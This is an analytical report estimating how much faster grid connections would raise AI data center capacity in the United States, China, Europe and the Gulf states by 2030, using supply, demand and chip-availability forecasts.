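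A model of trade in computing services avoids some of these problems by calculating what each country could offer. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank paper, calibrates such a model for 85 countries. Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of computing and sells at a world price, so production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries. Kyrgyzstan is potentially the cheapest producer but has just 5 MW of data centers. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most investment among developing countries, though their costs rank in the middle.

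Financing can outweigh cheap power. In Lokshin's model, a developer who pays 10 percentage points more for capital has to charge about $0.29 more per chip-hour, which is four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers. This is good evidence that cheap electricity is not enough to attract AI data centers. It is weaker evidence about slow grids, because a company may be willing to pay a high price for power and still have to wait five years for it.

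### A counterfactual definition

A more useful test compares each country with itself. It estimates how much more AI capacity the country would have by a given year if power arrived without delay and everything else stayed the same, including chips, money, buildings, export rules and the price of electricity.

> gain from faster power = capacity without power delays ÷ expected capacity − 1

Suppose a country will have chips equivalent to 10 million H100s, buildings for 12 million, money for 15 million and power for 8 million. Removing the power limit would raise its capacity from 8 million to 10 million, a gain of 25%. If it had chips equivalent to only 7 million, the gain would be zero because chips would be the limit, even if the queue for grid connections were long.

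How much electricity explains also depends on whether the question is about the level of capacity, its growth, its timing or its location. Suppose a country's AI data center capacity would grow 30% a year and reach 100 GW in 2030 if power were available instantly. If every site opens a year late, the country has 77 GW in 2030 and reaches 100 GW in 2031. The delay lowers 2030 capacity by 23% but leaves the growth rate at 30%. If developers avoid the delay by building in another region of the same country, national capacity does not change.

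### The United States to 2030

Three forecasts of American data center capacity give a low, a high and a very high case for growth from 2026 to 2030:

- In the low case, capacity reaches 118 GW in 2030, the forecast in BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026). Goldman Sachs figures reported by the American Public Power Association imply about 45 GW at the end of 2025, so this is growth of 73 GW.
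- In the high case, grid power supplied to data centers rises from 64.4 GW in 2025 to 183.2 GW in 2030, according to S&P Global (2026), an increase of 119 GW. These figures include cryptocurrency mining and are probably capacity rather than average use. Running 64.4 GW all year would take 564 TWh, almost three times what American data centers used in 2024.
- In the very high case, developers add 236 GW, the total that SemiAnalysis's forecast implies if its figures are yearly additions. If its 84 GW is instead a five-year total, the forecast falls between the other two.

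The calculation below uses Goldman Sachs's assumption that data centers draw 70% of their capacity. In it, net accredited supply additions rise from 15 GW in 2026 to 20 GW in 2030, in line with SemiAnalysis's estimate, and other users' demand grows by 5.5 GW a year.

On-site plants supply either 15 GW or 40 GW. The lower figure is near the middle of the IEA's range and roughly matches a projection reported by S&P Global that on-site generation will meet about a quarter of new data center demand by 2030. The higher figure is about what data centers with on-site power would draw if their IT capacity doubled every year from 3 GW at the end of 2026.

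| Change from 2026 to 2030 (GW) | Low demand | High demand | Very high demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center capacity | 73 | 119 | 236 |
| Data center power draw | 51 | 83 | 165 |
| Accredited grid additions | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| Load they can serve with a 15% reserve margin | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Other users' growth | −28 | −28 | −28 |
| Grid supply left for data centers | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Balance with 15 GW of on-site supply | +12 | −20 | −102 |
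| Balance with 40 GW of on-site supply | +37 | +5 | −77 |

In the low case, the United States has enough power even if on-site generation grows slowly. In the high case, the outcome depends on how many on-site plants developers finish. If they finish only 15 GW, the 20 GW shortage would leave about 29 GW of data center capacity without power, and removing the power limit would raise the national total by almost a fifth. In the very high case, removing the limit would raise the total by 64% with plenty of on-site supply and by about 108% without it.

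Data center demand is the assumption that matters most:

| Assumption | Range | Change in the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in data center power draw | 51–165 GW | 114 GW |
| Accreditation of batteries, at 24 GW of new batteries a year | 30–70% | 42 GW |
| On-site supply | 15–40 GW | 25 GW |
| Other users' growth at peak | 28–53 GW | 25 GW |

The last range reflects the difference between average and peak demand. The lower end applies if other users' added demand is constant through the day, and the upper end applies if it is as uneven as demand on American grids today, where the average is about 53% of the peak. That unevenness alone would turn the low case's 12 GW surplus into a 13 GW shortage.

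The calculation leaves out flexible use, which would narrow the gap. If data centers used a fifth of the 76 GW that Duke University researchers found at their lowest curtailment level, the extra 15 GW would close most of the gap in the high case. Known commitments to flexible use are still far smaller.

Demand forecasts have also been unstable. BloombergNEF raised its 2030 forecast by 52%, or about 40 GW, between December 2025 and July 2026, mainly because developers had announced another 101 GW of projects. Such announcements are weak evidence of demand, since industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data center power requests disappear when developers have to pay. But S&P Global also raised its forecast by more than half in less than a year, so forecasters have recently been more likely to underestimate growth than to overestimate it.

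### Checking demand against the supply of chips

A power shortage reduces AI capacity only if there are chips to run. The chip sales that Bloomberg Intelligence projects could support up to 325 GW of new data center capacity worldwide between 2023 and 2033 if nothing else limited it, according to *Latest BloombergNEF US data center capacity forecast*, a forum post summarizing the research.

Chips sold by the end of 2025 need about 30 GW of that, which leaves 295 GW for the next eight years. An even spread would add 37 GW a year, or 184 GW by the end of 2030. At its current 72% share, the United States would get about 133 GW of this, or about 5 GW more if the 30 GW estimate is 10 GW too high. Sales will almost certainly grow over the period, which would make the true figure lower. On this outlook, there are enough chips for the high case but not for the very high one, unless ordinary data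 centers also grow very quickly.

Recent chip sales point to much faster growth than Bloomberg Intelligence expects. If the power that new chips need keeps growing 1.8 times a year, from 18–27 GW in 2026, new chips will use up the remaining 295 GW in 2029 or 2030, at least three years early. Sales have shown little sign of slowing so far. Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips doubled in a single quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI.

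The very high case also fits within Europe 2031's limit on chipmaking equipment, which would allow the United States about 255 GW of AI capacity by 2031. But memory is likely to stay scarce until at least the end of 2027, and customers would have to pay for all this computing. The high case therefore seems the most plausible of the three, and growth seems more likely to exceed it than to fall short of it.

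### Timing and location within the United States

Power supply is tighter around 2027 than the five-year totals show. Goldman Sachs expects American developers to add 13.6 GW of capacity in 2026 and 36.3 GW in 2027, which would raise power demand from 41 GW to 66 GW in one year. The grid can spare about 9 GW of new supply for data centers in 2027, and on-site plants would add about 3 GW if they doubled their output. That leaves roughly 13 GW of the new demand unmet, which fits SemiAnalysis's estimate that spare grid capacity turns negative that year.

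Some of those sites will probably open in 2028 or 2029 instead. By 2030 the grid could add about 12 GW a year for data centers, enough to make up the 20 GW shortage in the high case in less than two years if demand stopped growing. Demand will probably keep growing, so the delay could persist. Even with only the supply in the calculation, U.S. data center capacity would grow by 25–31% a year from 2026 to 2030.

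SemiAnalysis has barely changed its forecast for 2026, which suggests that power has so far had more effect on where companies build and what they pay than on how much they build.

Electricity most clearly affects where in the United States data centers are built. BloombergNEF forecast in December 2025 that data center capacity in PJM could reach 31 GW by 2030, while the EIA expected 28.7 GW of new generation there by then. MishTalk's *How Much Additional Power Will Data Centers Need by 2035?* quotes this comparison, which overstates the shortage because the 31 GW includes existing data centers. PJM still has less capacity than its developers want, and some of them can move to regions with shorter waits without changing the national total.

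If the waits grew across the whole country, developers might also look abroad. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, an extra year of delay would drop the United States from second to fifth of ten countries, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada. But the differences in value are small. The UAE's advantage over the United States is 3.5%, less than a developer would gain from 5% more revenue.

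### What faster power would add in each place

These estimates apply the counterfactual to 2030:

| Place | Gain in capacity from power without delay | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 15%, with a plausible range of 0–65% | Moderate that there is a gain, low on its size |
| China | Close to zero | High |
| Europe | Up to about a third | Moderate that there is a gain, low on its size |
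| Gulf states | Small | Low |

The American estimate is close to the result for high demand and slow growth in on-site supply. More on-site plants or flexible use could reduce the gain to zero, while chip sales that stay on trend could make it several times larger. A gain of zero is unlikely because the two lower forecasts probably already leave out some projects that cannot get power, so demand without power delays would be higher than both.

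In China, chips are so scarce that expanding the grid faster would add almost nothing to AI compute capacity. More memory would not end the chip shortage soon. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China produces in 2028, Huawei's output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Large legal imports of Nvidia chips could raise China's capacity much faster, with no change to its grid. Electricity mainly influences which Chinese regions get the data centers.

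Even if power causes every delay in the IEA's forecast, Europe could gain only about a third more capacity by removing those delays. That is small compared with its gap with the United States, so a lack of investment and customers must explain most of the difference. Power matters more within Europe, because a developer can cut years from the wait for power by choosing Italy or Scotland over Frankfurt or London.

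The Gulf states would gain little from getting power to sites faster because quick access to power is already their main attraction. Developers would have much less reason to build in the UAE if a site there took 42 months to open, as in Germany, instead of 22. Electricity helps explain why the region has large projects, but chip licenses and the risk of war are more likely to determine how many of them open.

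The plans are large compared with what exists today. Epoch AI's database of clusters lists a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi for 2030 and a 1.5 GW site in Saudi Arabia, where the first 300 MW is due in 2028. Power could become a limit if the American government licenses enough chips to fill these sites, especially in Saudi Arabia, whose solar additions are still small. Confidence is low because the projects are mostly unbuilt and their database entries predate the 2026 war.
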